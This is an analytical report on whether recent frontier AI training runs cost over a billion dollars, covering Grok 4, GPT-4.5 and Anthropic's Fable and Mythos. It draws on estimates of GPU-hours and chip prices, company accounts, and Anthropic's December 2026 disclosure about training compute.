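At 246 million hours, Grok 4's training run would have cost a billion dollars only if xAI paid at least $4.07 an hour, which is very unlikely under the default test. The price range Epoch AI used for GPT-4.5 gives less than a 1% chance of a price that high, and SemiAnalysis recorded only $1.70 an hour for one-year H100 contracts in October 2025. At the list price of $5.51 an hour, the run would cost about $1.36 billion. The $5.27 an hour that Anthropic pays SpaceX would also bring the cost above a billion dollars, but that is a 2026 price.

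If Grok 4 did cost a billion dollars, the more plausible explanation is that the estimate of its GPU-hours is too low. At $2 an hour, it would have needed 500 million GPU-hours, about twice Epoch AI's figure. With 200 million for pretraining, that leaves 300 million for reinforcement learning, or 62 days on all 200,000 chips. Colossus could have supplied that, but reinforcement learning would then have used one and a half times as many GPU-hours as pretraining, which is more than "at pretraining scale" naturally means.

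The calculation used for GPT-4.5 gives a rough probability that Grok 4's training run cost more than a billion dollars. It combines the price range of $1.50 to $3 an hour with a range for the number of hours, which Epoch AI calls significantly uncertain. If there is an 80% chance that the estimate of 246 million hours is within a factor of 1.5 of the true number, the probability is about 6%. If the factor is 2, it is 14%. The estimate is more likely to be too low than too high, so about 15% seems reasonable.

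If the hardware is depreciated over six years, a billion-dollar training run for Grok 4 is practically impossible. Each H100-hour then costs about 92 cents, including electricity, so the run would have needed nearly 1.1 billion H100-hours to reach a billion dollars. The H100s and H200s at Colossus could have supplied about that many only by running without a break from the day the site opened until xAI released the model.

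## Do experiments, failed attempts and staff take a model past a billion dollars?

Developing GPT-4.5 probably cost more than a billion dollars if the total includes experiments, abandoned attempts and staff, although the final run cost only about $400 million. Reasonable estimates of the total range from about $1 billion to $4 billion, depending on how much of OpenAI's general research spending is counted toward the model.

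### How much research computing goes into final runs

Denain and Wu compared the cost of final training runs with the cost of all research computing at OpenAI and two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai.

| Company | Period | Research computing | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
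| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

That puts the final runs at about $480 million for OpenAI, $32 million for MiniMax and $27 million for Z.ai. The rest of the money went to experiments and other research.

The two Chinese companies disclosed their spending on research computing when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. Denain and Wu estimated the cost of the companies' final runs from the FLOP used to train each published model, with ranges for utilisation and the hourly price of a chip. They matched each spending period with the models released one quarter later, because a company pays for the computing some months before a model comes out.

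MiniMax's higher share depends heavily on its Hailuo video models. Excluding their final runs lowers the share to 12.2%, but that understates the share for the remaining models, because the total still includes research spending on Hailuo. MiniMax's total may also be wrong. In a separate breakdown, Epoch AI gives $142 million for the first nine months of 2025, slightly more than Denain and Wu give for those months and the previous quarter together. Unless the two figures measure different things, at least one is wrong. A higher total would mean a lower share for final runs.

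Z.ai's figure covers only what it paid other companies for computing. It also owns some hardware, so its true share is probably a little below 12.3%. Denain and Wu give two ranges for utilisation in reinforcement learning, 5% to 20% in the article and 1% to 10% in its appendix. The lower range would make final runs more expensive, so the true share could instead be higher.

Even allowing for these problems, final runs account for well under half of the spending. But these are small companies, and MiniMax's entire research computing for a year cost about a third as much as GPT-4.5's final run. OpenAI's figures are therefore the most relevant to a model that might have cost a billion dollars.

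### OpenAI's computing bill for 2024

OpenAI owned almost no chips in 2024, so its computing bill was rent. Citing press reports about documents OpenAI had shared with investors, Epoch AI puts the year's spending at $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for running models for customers, and $1 billion for research computing "amortized over multiple years".

OpenAI was spreading its research computing expense over several years, so the $1 billion is only part of what it spent. The documents apparently did not give the number of years. Epoch AI assumed two and doubled the figure to $2 billion, which brings the total to $5 billion when training is included. If OpenAI used three years, the total would be $6 billion, and final runs would make up 8% of it. If it didn't spread the expense at all, the total would be $4 billion, and final runs would make up 12%.

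Doubling also assumes that the whole charge came from research done in 2024. If some of it was the second instalment on research from 2023, OpenAI spent less than $2 billion on research computing in 2024, even if it spread the cost of research over two years.

The conclusion doesn't depend on this assumption, though. The final runs cost about $480 million, only 16% of the $3 billion that OpenAI classified as training. Most of that $3 billion must have gone to something other than the final runs of the models the company released in the following months.

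The documents date from September 2024, so the last quarter is a projection. Epoch AI checked the total against OpenAI's revenue of around $3.7 billion and reports of heavy losses, which together imply spending well above $4 billion. TechSpot's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* (2026) later gave the same revenue for 2024. Revenue and losses on this scale make a computing bill of roughly $6 billion plausible, but the check is loose and doesn't show how the bill divides between training and research.

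GPT-4.5 accounts for about four-fifths of the $480 million. The rest covers GPT-4o, the first reasoning models, the video generator Sora Turbo and some smaller models. The share of the $5 billion that went to final runs is therefore about as uncertain as the estimate for GPT-4.5. It would be 6% if that run cost $205 million and 17% if it cost $750 million.

### What the staff cost

Cottier and colleagues estimated that research staff made up 29% to 49% of the development cost of GPT-3, OPT-175B, GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra. They counted the contributors named in each model's paper, guessed how much of their time the project took, and multiplied by typical pay at AI companies. For every model except Gemini Ultra, they assumed the typical contributor spent about 20% of a full-time job on it. Median pay was $330,000 a year, including shares. Without the shares, staff made up 19% to 33% of the cost.

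The 49% is for Gemini Ultra and is probably unusually high. Google gets its own chips cheaply, so other costs make up a larger share of the total. The paper also lists 941 contributors, compared with 284 for GPT-4, though many of the 941 may have done very little.

These percentages use the amortised cost of the chips. At rental prices, the same staff would make up roughly 17% to 32% of the total. The newer company accounts fit that range. According to Epoch AI, MiniMax spent $48 million on staff and $142 million on research computing in the first nine months of 2025, and Z.ai spent $72 million and $183 million in the first half of the year. Staff therefore made up 25% of this combined spending at MiniMax and 28% at Z.ai, though the staff figures seem to include employees who do no research.

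When computing is priced at rental rates, staff add roughly 20% to 50% to its cost. That can push a model's total over a billion dollars if the computing already costs nearly that much, but the experiments add more.

### What GPT-4.5 cost in full

One way to estimate a model's full cost is to multiply the cost of its final run by 2.2, Cottier and colleagues' median ratio of total computing to final-run computing. Their evidence comes from older models. BLOOM's developers used about 63% of their computing on smaller versions of the model, and OPT-175B's developers put the total at "roughly 2x" the largest run.

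At the median ratio, GPT-4.5's $390 million becomes about $860 million. Staff bring it to between $1.0 billion and $1.3 billion.

That is very close to a billion dollars, given how uncertain the inputs are. If the errors in the ratio and in the cost of the final run are independent, there is about a 40% chance that the computing alone cost more than a billion dollars. Including staff raises the chance to a little under 60%.

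The other way is to start from OpenAI's total and assign GPT-4.5 a share of it. If research spending is divided among models in proportion to the cost of their final runs, GPT-4.5's share is about four-fifths of the $5 billion, or $4.1 billion. That share stays between about $3.5 billion and $4.5 billion for any GPT-4.5 run cost from $205 million to $750 million, because GPT-4.5 accounts for most of the spending on final runs in every case.

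| What GPT-4.5 pays for | Cost |
|---|---|
| Its final run | $390 million |
| 2.2 times its final run | $860 million |
| The same, plus staff | $1.0–1.3 billion |
| Its final run, plus a quarter of OpenAI's other research computing | $1.5 billion |
| Research computing in proportion to its final run | $4.1 billion |

The fourth row divides the rest of the research computing equally among GPT-4.5, GPT-4o, the reasoning models and Sora. The last two rows leave out staff costs.

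OpenAI's total was about ten times the cost of its final runs, while the median ratio in Cottier and colleagues' study is 2.2. Part of the difference is that Cottier and colleagues tried to count the computing that went into one model, whereas OpenAI's bill covers everything its researchers did that year. Research may also have become a larger part of the work since the period their evidence covers, when companies had fewer chips for experiments. The ratio for GPT-4.5 is probably between the two.

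By the same method, the models of 2023 still cost less than a billion dollars. Gemini Ultra's cost rises from $192 million to about $420 million with experiments, and to a little over $600 million with staff. But Grok 4's rises from $490 million to nearly $1.1 billion before staff costs.

### Who should pay for shared experiments?

The obvious objection to the $4.1 billion figure is that experiments serve many models. A company that works out how to keep training stable on a large cluster will use that knowledge for years. Counting the whole cost of that experiment toward GPT-4.5 leaves none of it to count toward later models that use the result. Some research isn't for any particular model. Anthropic estimated that safety work took about 6% of its research computing in one week of July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*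 (2026).

Dividing research costs in proportion to final runs also understates the cost of a model that needs a great deal of research but only a small final run. For example, if the reinforcement learning for one of OpenAI's first reasoning models cost $10 million, this rule would assign it only about $100 million of research, even though a new training method presumably took a lot of experimenting. The rule would assign much of the cost of that work to GPT-4.5 simply because GPT-4.5 was big.

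OpenAI's research in 2024 also doesn't match the research for GPT-4.5. Work on that model began about two years before its release, so some of its research was done in 2023. Some of OpenAI's research in 2024 was for later models.

The argument for counting the experiments is that no model could exist without them, so a total that leaves them out understates what it takes to build one. A company with $400 million but no prior research could not have trained GPT-4.5, because it wouldn't have known which design to use, how to mix the data or how to keep the run from failing.

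This is true of the first company to build such a model, but later ones can learn a good deal from it and need not pay for the same experiments themselves. Denain and Wu note that companies behind the frontier can read published research, train on the outputs of leading models, or find out that something is possible. They cite Anthropic's disclosure that MiniMax had extracted more than 13 million exchanges from its Claude models. MiniMax's higher share of spending on final runs fits this idea, but Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's, and three companies are too few to settle it.

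A fairer rule would charge a model with whatever the company would have saved by not building it. For GPT-4.5, this includes the large test runs OpenAI did to prepare for it, but not general research that would have gone ahead anyway. Nobody outside OpenAI can calculate that amount, but the computing reaches a billion dollars if GPT-4.5 was responsible for only about $610 million, or roughly 14%, of the other $4.5 billion. The earlier large run for Orion may account for $200 million of that, if it was half the size of the final one.

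GPT-4.5 was OpenAI's largest model and the company had meant it to be GPT-5, so 14% seems a modest share. Including staff, there is perhaps an 80% chance that its full development cost passed a billion dollars, but the $4.1 billion figure is much harder to defend.

This broad definition hardly separates one leading model from another, because today's research budgets are so large. Anthropic's computing bill for the first half of 2026 was $8.9 billion, most of it for research and development (Downing 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*). Almost any flagship model will cost more than a billion dollars if its cost includes a large part of a budget like that.

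### Where a run begins and ends

The default test counts only the final run, which avoids the argument about shared research. But it requires deciding where that run starts and ends, and newer training methods have made this harder.

A developer can train an older model further. OpenAI did this with GPT-4o, producing versions that generate images or operate a computer. Epoch AI knew little about the extra training, so it estimated that it used anywhere from 1% to 100% of the computing used for the original model. It's also unclear how much was continued pretraining and how much post-training.

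Suppose a company spends $700 million on pretraining a model and, a year later, $400 million on training it further with newer data. The training cost $1.1 billion in total, although neither job cost a billion. The new model passes the default test, which counts all the training that directly produced it, but would fail for someone who requires a single uninterrupted computation. A drawback of the default test is that a model the company keeps updating will eventually reach a billion dollars, however small the updates are.

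Several products can also share one base model. Epoch AI presumed that OpenAI built its o1 reasoning model on GPT-4o, with extra training that used between 1% and 30% as much computing as GPT-4o's own training. At 40% utilisation and $2 per H100-hour, GPT-4o would have cost about $31 million, near the middle of Epoch AI's range. At the same efficiency, the extra training for o1 would have cost between $300,000 and $9 million. At the upper end, o1 would have cost about $9 million excluding the base model, or $40 million including it.

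The default test includes the base model's pretraining, as it does for Grok 4, so GPT-4o's pretraining counts towards the cost of both models. Denain and Wu count a shared base only once in their totals for each company.

Reinforcement learning causes a different difficulty because it has no natural end. A developer usually decides in advance how much data to use in pretraining, but it can stop reinforcement learning when the scores look good enough, release the model, and carry on from the same point. DeepSeek's R1-Zero went from about 10% to 71% on a mathematics competition in 8,000 steps of reinforcement learning, according to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*. If a developer released one version halfway through such a process and another at the end, the second could be counted as either a new model or the same run a few weeks later.

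When reinforcement learning was a small part of a run's cost, its end date mattered little. Epoch AI estimated that the computing used for reasoning training was growing tenfold every three to five months, while pretraining computing was growing four- to fivefold a year. Growth that fast can't last long, since even tenfold every five months is about 250-fold in a year. But a short period of it could be enough for the end date of the reinforcement learning to determine whether a run cost a billion dollars.

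Developers increasingly train models on text that other models have written. For Microsoft's phi-4, generating this text, partly with OpenAI's stronger GPT-4o, took computing equal to about 25% of the pretraining budget. Epoch AI calls phi-4 a relatively extreme case. At the same ratio, an $800 million pretraining run would come with $200 million of data generation, and would reach a billion dollars only if that expense were included.

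The default test leaves out generating the data, because that doesn't change the new model's parameters. Epoch AI's compute estimates also leave it out, as did President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, while the EU's rules include it. None of them clearly settles whether to count the cost of training the model that wrote the data, which can be much larger than the cost of generating the data. In an early example, DistilBERT kept 97% of the abilities of a larger model called BERT for 3% of the computing, but it relied on BERT having already been trained.

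## What limits do company accounts set?

A training run cannot cost more than its developer spent on all computing during the run. This limit rules out a billion-dollar run at Anthropic in 2023 and very nearly rules one out in 2024. Anthropic could have paid for one from late 2025, and OpenAI from 2024 at the latest.

The argument doesn't require guessing how many chips a developer used, how long they ran or how efficiently they worked. But it only sets an upper limit on what a run cost. A company that spent $5 billion on computing in four months could have done a billion-dollar run in that time, or ten runs at $50 million each.

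Most leading runs last two to four months, so a full year's spending is usually too high a limit. When spending grows quickly, dividing the year's total by three is also inaccurate, because the limit depends on which months the run covered. If spending grows steadily at fourfold a year, the first four months account for about 20% of the year's total and the last four for about 49%. The estimates below for parts of 2024 and early 2025 use those shares.

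### When the ceiling fails

The argument works best for companies that rent their chips. The company in the earlier example owns 100,000 chips, bought at $40,000 each. Its accounts show about $667 million a year in depreciation over six years, plus roughly $90 million for electricity. Yet those chips can supply 876 million GPU-hours a year, worth $1.75 billion at $2 an hour. The company could therefore do a run that passes the default test in a year when its computing expense was well under a billion dollars. If the purchase price is counted instead of depreciation, the limit is $4 billion in the year the company bought the chips and almost zero afterwards.

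OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, so this problem hardly affects them yet. It may later, because Anthropic plans to set up its own data centres, as Forlini (2026) reported in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*.

Free or discounted computing is a bigger worry for Anthropic, because some of its suppliers are also its investors. According to Axios' *Anthropic bites back in the compute wars with Amazon partnership* (2026), Anthropic committed more than $100 billion over a decade to computing from Amazon, while Amazon invested $5 billion with an option for up to $20 billion more. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* reports that Amazon had already put $8.0 billion into Anthropic's convertible notes between 2023 and 2025, nearly as much as Anthropic seems to have spent on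 computing in those three years. If Amazon charges Anthropic less than it would charge another large customer, Anthropic's accounts understate what its runs would cost under the default test.

Companies also record some costs late, as OpenAI did with the research computing costs it spread over several years. Payments can come even later. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute* describes how outside investors lend the money for Anthropic's chips upfront, backed by the company's promise of long-term payments. An expense figure is therefore safer than a cash figure, since companies normally record an expense when they use the computing, regardless of when they pay for it.

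### Anthropic in 2023 and 2024

Anthropic spent $433 million on computing and infrastructure in 2023, according to Josh You of Epoch AI in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. Even if Anthropic had used all the computing it bought that year to train one model, the run would have cost less than half a billion dollars. Discounts are unlikely to change this conclusion. To get a billion dollars' worth of computing for $433 million, Anthropic would have needed an average discount of 57%, and the run would have left no computing for experiments or customers.

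Two rough calculations give similar totals for 2024. Fourfold growth from $433 million gives about $1.7 billion. The second calculation multiplies Anthropic's revenue by its projected ratio of server spending to revenue. Aigazine's *Anthropic projects lower infrastructure costs than OpenAI* reported internal projections that put server spending at around 600% of revenue. IANS's *AI firm Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO, reports $16.3 billion half-year revenue* (2026) gave Anthropic's 2024 revenue as $386 million, so the result is about $2.3 billion.

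Depending on which total is used, a four-month run at the end of 2024 could have cost at most about $850 million to $1.1 billion, and that limit includes the computing that served customers. To cost a billion dollars, a nine-month run from January to September would have needed 70% to 95% of Anthropic's computing spending in those months. Either run is technically possible at the higher total, but no company that was also selling a chatbot and preparing its next models would have put so much of its computing into one run.

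Amodei's April 2024 remark about models then in training is poor evidence that Anthropic itself was training a billion-dollar model. The company probably spent between $340 million and $450 million on all its computing in the first four months of that year, so most of the spending on any such run would still have been to come.

### Anthropic in 2025

Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on research computing in 2025 and $2.7 billion running models for customers, or $6.8 billion in total. Both figures come from The Information's reporting in December 2025, before the year's accounts were final.

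Anthropic's later filing supports the total of $6.8 billion for 2025. The company spent $4.381 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first nine months of that year, according to Sacra's research profile *Anthropic*. That total would leave about $2.4 billion for the last quarter, which fits well with the roughly $3.4 billion Anthropic spent in the following quarter.

The split between research and customers is less certain. The Information reported $4.1 billion for "training", and Epoch AI took this to mean all research computing. The $2.7 billion for serving customers is 60% of $4.5 billion in revenue, based on a reported gross margin of 40%. But the cost of serving customers can include things other than chips, and a company may record the computing for free users elsewhere.

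Assuming this split, a billion-dollar run would have used 15% of Anthropic's computing budget for the year and 24% of its research computing. These shares depend heavily on when the run took place. In the first four months, Anthropic probably spent about $1.3 billion on computing, including $800 million on research, so a billion-dollar run in that period is very unlikely. In the last four months, it spent about $3.1 billion, including perhaps $1.9 billion on research. A billion-dollar run would then have taken a little over half the research computing, which is a heavy commitment but one a company could make for a flagship model.

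### Anthropic in 2026

Anthropic applied to list its shares in October 2026 with its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document an American company files before selling stock to the public. Its computing and infrastructure expense for the first half of the year was $8.945 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). An amended filing a week later reported $9.863 billion for the third quarter, more than the first two quarters combined. Sacra's ratio of revenue to computing implies about $5.6 billion for the second quarter, leaving about $3.4 billion for the first.

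The table's last column assumes that research took 60% of computing in 2026, the share Epoch AI estimated for 2025. Downing interprets the filing to mean that most of Anthropic's computing in the first half went to research and development. That is consistent with a 60% share but doesn't confirm it.

| Period | Computing and infrastructure | Share taken by a $1 billion run | Share of research computing |
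|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $433 million | 231% | – |
| 2024 | $1.7–2.3 billion (estimate) | 43–58% | – |
| 2025 | $6.8 billion (estimate) | 15% | 24% |
| First half of 2026 | $8.9 billion | 11% | 19% |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $9.9 billion | 10% | 17% |

By the summer of 2026, Anthropic could have paid for a billion-dollar run with about a tenth of what it spent on computing in one quarter. The third-quarter accounts are unaudited, but only a very large error would change this.

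Part of the jump in the third quarter came from higher prices. According to the amended filing, quoted in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026), $5.0 billion of the quarter's computing costs came from short-term commitments, which cost significantly more than comparable capacity under multi-year contracts. Anthropic doesn't give the price difference. If short-term capacity cost twice as much, the whole quarter's computing would have cost about $7.4 billion at multi-year contract prices.

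High prices also mean that a smaller run can cost a billion dollars. At the $5.27 an hour that Anthropic pays SpaceX, the 185 million H100-hours in the middle estimate for GPT-4.5 would cost $975 million. If Anthropic put a large run on short-term capacity, that run could have passed a billion dollars without being much larger than the leading runs of 2024 and 2025. But Anthropic may well have used its most expensive capacity to serve customers and trained its models on the cheaper long contracts.

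The upper limit that company accounts set will soon be too high to reveal much about the cost of a single run. According to Sacra, Anthropic has purchase commitments and leases worth $69.8 billion due in the twelve months after September 2026, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. A billion-dollar run would be 1.4% of that.

### What the accounting categories include

The "compute and infrastructure" line covers research as well as the computing used to answer customers' questions, and the word "infrastructure" suggests that it also includes supporting equipment and services. The limit on what a training run could have cost is therefore lower than the amount on that line.

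For a company like Anthropic, "research and development" normally includes researchers' pay as well as the computing they use. That computing includes small experiments, abandoned attempts, tests of finished models and the final runs of every model in progress. When a press report says a company spent $4.1 billion on "training", the figure usually covers all of these costs.

Company accounts have no line for a single training run, and companies have little reason to add one. Accounts divide spending by period and purpose, while a run can start in one quarter and finish in the next. American accounting rules generally require companies to expense research costs as they occur, so companies don't have to assign those costs to particular products. Doing so could also be arbitrary. Sacra notes that Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 use the same underlying model with different safeguards, so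 there is no clear way to divide the training cost between them.

Anthropic has published some figures that are more detailed than those in its accounts. In September 2026, its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that the public should be able to track three things, including how computing is divided among different uses. EconoTimes reported that in one week of July, 6% of Anthropic's research computing went to safety work and about 12% to research done by AI.

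If research took 60% of the third-quarter total, it cost about $5.9 billion. Removing safety work lowers the ceiling to $5.6 billion, and removing AI-driven research as well lowers it to about $4.9 billion, which still leaves ample room for a billion-dollar run. The second subtraction may remove too much, because the two categories could overlap and AI-driven research could include some work that feeds directly into a final run. One week is also a small sample, and the shares would probably differ depending on whether a large pretraining run was under way.

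Knowing the share of research computing that goes to final runs would lower the ceiling much further, but Anthropic hasn't published it. At OpenAI's 2024 share of 9.6%, all of Anthropic's final runs in the first nine months of 2026 would have cost about $1.1 billion together, so a single billion-dollar run would have left almost nothing for the company's other models. At MiniMax's share of 22.6%, the total would be about $2.5 billion, and a billion-dollar run would be quite possible. Neither company is a close match for Anthropic in 2026, so the calculation mostly shows that a company could afford a billion-dollar run more than ten times over and still never have done one.

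### OpenAI

By 2024, OpenAI was already spending enough on computing that its accounts can't rule out a billion-dollar run. Epoch AI's figures put that year's computing costs at about $6.8 billion, with $5 billion for research and $1.8 billion for serving customers. Spread evenly over the year, the research spending comes to about $1.7 billion every four months.

A billion-dollar training run for GPT-4.5 between May and September 2024 would have taken about 60% of OpenAI's research computing for those months, while the middle estimate of $390 million would have taken 23%. The company was also training its first reasoning models and doing a great deal of experimental work at the time. The accounts therefore make the lower figure more plausible, though they don't rule out a billion dollars.

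The best figure for later years comes from Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute*, he testified that the company would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, triple what it spent in 2025. That implies about $17 billion for 2025. TechSpot's figures for that year, revenue of $13 billion and a loss of $21 billion, suggest total costs of up to $34 billion, easily enough to include that spending.

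A billion-dollar run would have taken 6% of OpenAI's spending on computing in 2025. If about three-quarters of that spending still went to research, as in 2024, the run would have taken roughly a quarter of four months' research computing. In 2026, it would take 2% of the computing spending planned for the year, or 6% of four months' spending.

The $50 billion is a plan, and plans in this industry have gone out of date quickly. *The great compute crunch* (Kim, April 2026) cited a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI and Anthropic together expected to spend nearly $65 billion that year on training and running their models. If OpenAI's share was $50 billion, Anthropic's was about $15 billion, but Anthropic had already spent $18.8 billion by the end of September. Even if OpenAI spent only half of what Brockman described, its accounts could not rule out a billion-dollar run.

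### xAI

xAI is harder to judge from its spending because it trained Grok 3 and Grok 4 in its own data centre. It is now part of SpaceX, which also rents computing to Anthropic and Google. Money that SpaceX spends on AI chips can therefore pay for the training of a competitor's model, and a total for the group says little about Grok.

The number of chips gives a better upper limit. At $2 an hour per chip, all the computing that the original Colossus cluster could have supplied before Grok 3 came out was worth about $806 million.

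By the time xAI released Grok 4, the total had reached about $2.2 billion, a much looser limit. A billion-dollar run would have taken 46% of that. This is a large share for a company that also had users to serve, though any pretraining shared with Grok 3 would count towards the billion.

Unlike a ceiling based on accounts, a ceiling based on chips doesn't depend on who owns the chips or how the owner depreciates them, but it does need a reliable count of the chips.

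### Google and Meta

Google and Meta own a great many chips, but Epoch AI points out that not all of that capacity goes to the teams that build their leading AI models. The companies also run huge search, advertising and social network businesses. Their published spending on servers and data centres covers all of this, so it is far too high to give a useful upper limit on the cost of one model.

Google's accounts also include computing that other developers use. Anthropic has committed to spend about $121.3 billion on Google's cloud, according to Rijo. When Anthropic trains a model there, Google records the chips as equipment and Anthropic records the rent as a computing expense. A limit on Gemini's cost based on Google's chip spending would therefore include some of the chips that trained Claude.

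Depreciation figures are no more helpful, because a change in accounting assumptions can alter them by more than the cost of a billion-dollar training run. Meta lowered its 2025 depreciation expense by almost $3 billion by assuming that its servers would last longer.

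## What is known about the largest runs of 2026?

Of the leading developers, Anthropic has given the clearest evidence of how much compute its training runs used. In December 2026 it disclosed that most of the Claude models it released that year each took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, which comes to about $140 million or less per model. Its largest models, Claude Mythos and Claude Fable, may be exceptions. The evidence on OpenAI, Google and xAI is much weaker.

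### Anthropic's disclosure

The figure came out of a debate about how to slow AI development. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had proposed that developers adopt limits based on pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a pretrained model predicts text (lower is better). Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss figures and argued that loss has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

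Kaplan added that most Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10^26 FLOP, including some that set new performance records, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said the same day that outsiders generally overestimate the computing power behind Claude and that some models used far less than 10^26 FLOP, according to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) from the Chinese technology site IT之家.

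The $140 million is the price of about 70 million H100-hours at $2 each, assuming 40% utilisation. At the $5.27 an hour that Anthropic pays SpaceX, the same hours would cost $370 million. They would cost a billion dollars only at more than $14 an hour, which is above the price in any of the large contracts discussed above.

Heavy use of reinforcement learning would raise the cost. If half of a run's 10^26 operations were reinforcement learning at only 5% utilisation, a pessimistic assumption, the run would take about 316 million H100-hours. At $2 an hour, it would cost about $630 million, still well short of a billion.

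That calculation assumes Anthropic's count covers post-training. backslashN (2026) reported in *backslashN's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, that McCandlish had confirmed this on Twitter. It's less clear how Anthropic counts a model made by further training an older one. The default test includes the older model's pretraining, so if Anthropic counted only the additional work, some models under the line would belong above it.

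Anthropic had a reason to publicise a low number. Since June 2026 it has argued that regulators should lower their compute threshold for large developers from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP, and the disclosure supports that argument. But a lower threshold would bring more of Anthropic's own models under regulation, and McCandlish acknowledged that publishing the information had a competitive downside. Neither seems like a good reason to understate the compute.

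The disclosure also fits an earlier statement by Anthropic about Claude Sonnet 3.7. Ethan Mollick, a professor who writes about AI, reported that the company had contacted him to say that the model was not a 10^26 FLOP model and had cost "a few tens of millions of dollars" to train, though future models would be much bigger. The programmer Simon Willison quoted Mollick's report on his blog. At the same prices, $30 million pays for about 2 × 10^25 FLOP.

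These costs are far below the five or ten billion dollars that Amodei predicted in 2024. A run at the 10^26 threshold costs $140 million, about one thirty-fifth of $5 billion.

### What "most" leaves open

Anthropic's 2026 releases ranged from the small Haiku models through Sonnet and Opus up to Fable and Mythos, so "most" of them could be under 10^26 FLOP even if every Fable and Mythos model was over it. Kaplan and McCandlish said that some of the models under 10^26 FLOP advanced the frontier, but an Opus model from early in the year could fit that description.

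Vladimir Nesov, who publishes detailed estimates of AI computing on LessWrong, read the statement this way in a reply to backslashN. He thought Mythos and Fable could well be above the threshold, and probably Opus 5.5 too. He put the later Opus 4 models below it and was unsure about Opus 5.

The loss figures suggest that Mythos Preview, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 may all come from a single very large pretraining run. The Chinese outlet 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) gives the losses in Kaplan's chart as 0.250 for both Mythos Preview (April) and Fable 5 (June), and 0.248 for Fable 5.1. Different runs could reach the same loss by chance, but a shared base model is the simpler explanation, especially as Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are known to share one.

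The disclosure covers only models that Anthropic released. Kaplan's chart also includes three internal models, from August, September and November, with losses of 0.238, 0.231 and 0.225, compared with 0.237 for Fable 5.2, the best released model. The November model is the strongest that Anthropic uses internally, and the 10^26 statement does not limit what it cost. Nesov guessed that it could be a new pretraining run with better methods rather than a much larger model. If so, it did not necessarily cost more than Fable 5.

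### What Fable and Mythos may have cost

Nesov estimates the size of Claude models partly from Anthropic's prices and apparent profit margin. Before the disclosure, he had guessed that the Opus 4 models took 3 × 10^26 FLOP in 8-bit arithmetic, on the equivalent of about 50,000 H100s. To bring them under Anthropic's threshold, he changed his guess to about 25,000 H100s using 16-bit arithmetic and lowered the number of active parameters from 650 billion to about 450 billion. Three months on 25,000 H100s would cost about $110 million at $2 per GPU-hour.

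Nesov used a figure of 3 × 10^26 FLOP in 16-bit arithmetic for Fable 5. That would take about 210 million H100-hours and cost $420 million, slightly more than the middle estimate for GPT-4.5. The figure is one analyst's tentative guess. Nesov introduced it with an "if", in an argument about how much computing a competitor would need to match the model, and did not show how he arrived at it.

The price of using Mythos gives a rough check. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, took its roughly fivefold higher price as a sign that the model was about five times larger. Nesov's revised guess for the Opus 4 models comes to about 7.5 × 10^25 FLOP. A model five times larger, trained on the same amount of text, would take about 3.8 × 10^26 FLOP and cost $530 million.

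If Anthropic had also used five times as much text, the run would have taken 25 times as much compute and cost about $2.6 billion. Anthropic probably spent less than that on all its research computing in the last four months of 2025, when much of the work on a model ready in April would have taken place. A model's price is also a weak guide to its size, because a company can charge extra for its best model or for scarce capacity.

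A LessWrong commenter on *my picture of the present in ai* guesses a much higher figure, about 10^27 FLOP each for Mythos and an OpenAI model code-named Spud. The commenter starts from the one to two gigawatts of computing that each company had in late 2025 and supposes that one run used 300 megawatts, enough to power about 200,000 H100s or 300,000 of Amazon's Trainium 2 chips. In three months, at 40% utilisation and in 8-bit arithmetic, either cluster would perform about 1.3 × 10^27 operations. On H100s, the run would take 440 million GPU-hours and cost $880 million.

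The 300-megawatt figure is the weak step in the estimate because it is based on what a company could have set aside, not on evidence of what it did set aside. At Anthropic, such a run would have used nearly half of the research computing for four months. The estimate is also the kind McCandlish had in mind when he said outsiders guess too high. Nesov's lower figure is easier to reconcile with both the accounts and the disclosure.

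Pretraining is only part of the final run, though. If Anthropic spent as many chip-hours on reinforcement learning as on pretraining, as xAI suggested it had for Grok 4, Nesov's figure would imply a total of $840 million. Fable 5.2 may have cost more than Fable 5. Nesov guesses that it is the same base model with further pretraining, in which case the default test would count the cost of both stages. Newer chips would lower the estimate for Fable 5. At $3.20 an hour for a GB300, pretraining it would have cost about $270 million instead of $420 million.

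A reasonable middle estimate for the total cost of the most expensive Fable or Mythos model is about $500 million. If there is a 90% chance that this estimate is within a factor of three of the true cost, the chance that the model cost at least a billion dollars is about 15%. If the factor is ten, the chance is about 31%. The 15% figure seems more sensible, because Anthropic's spending at the time leaves little room for the very high costs that a factor of ten allows.

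### The run Anthropic postponed

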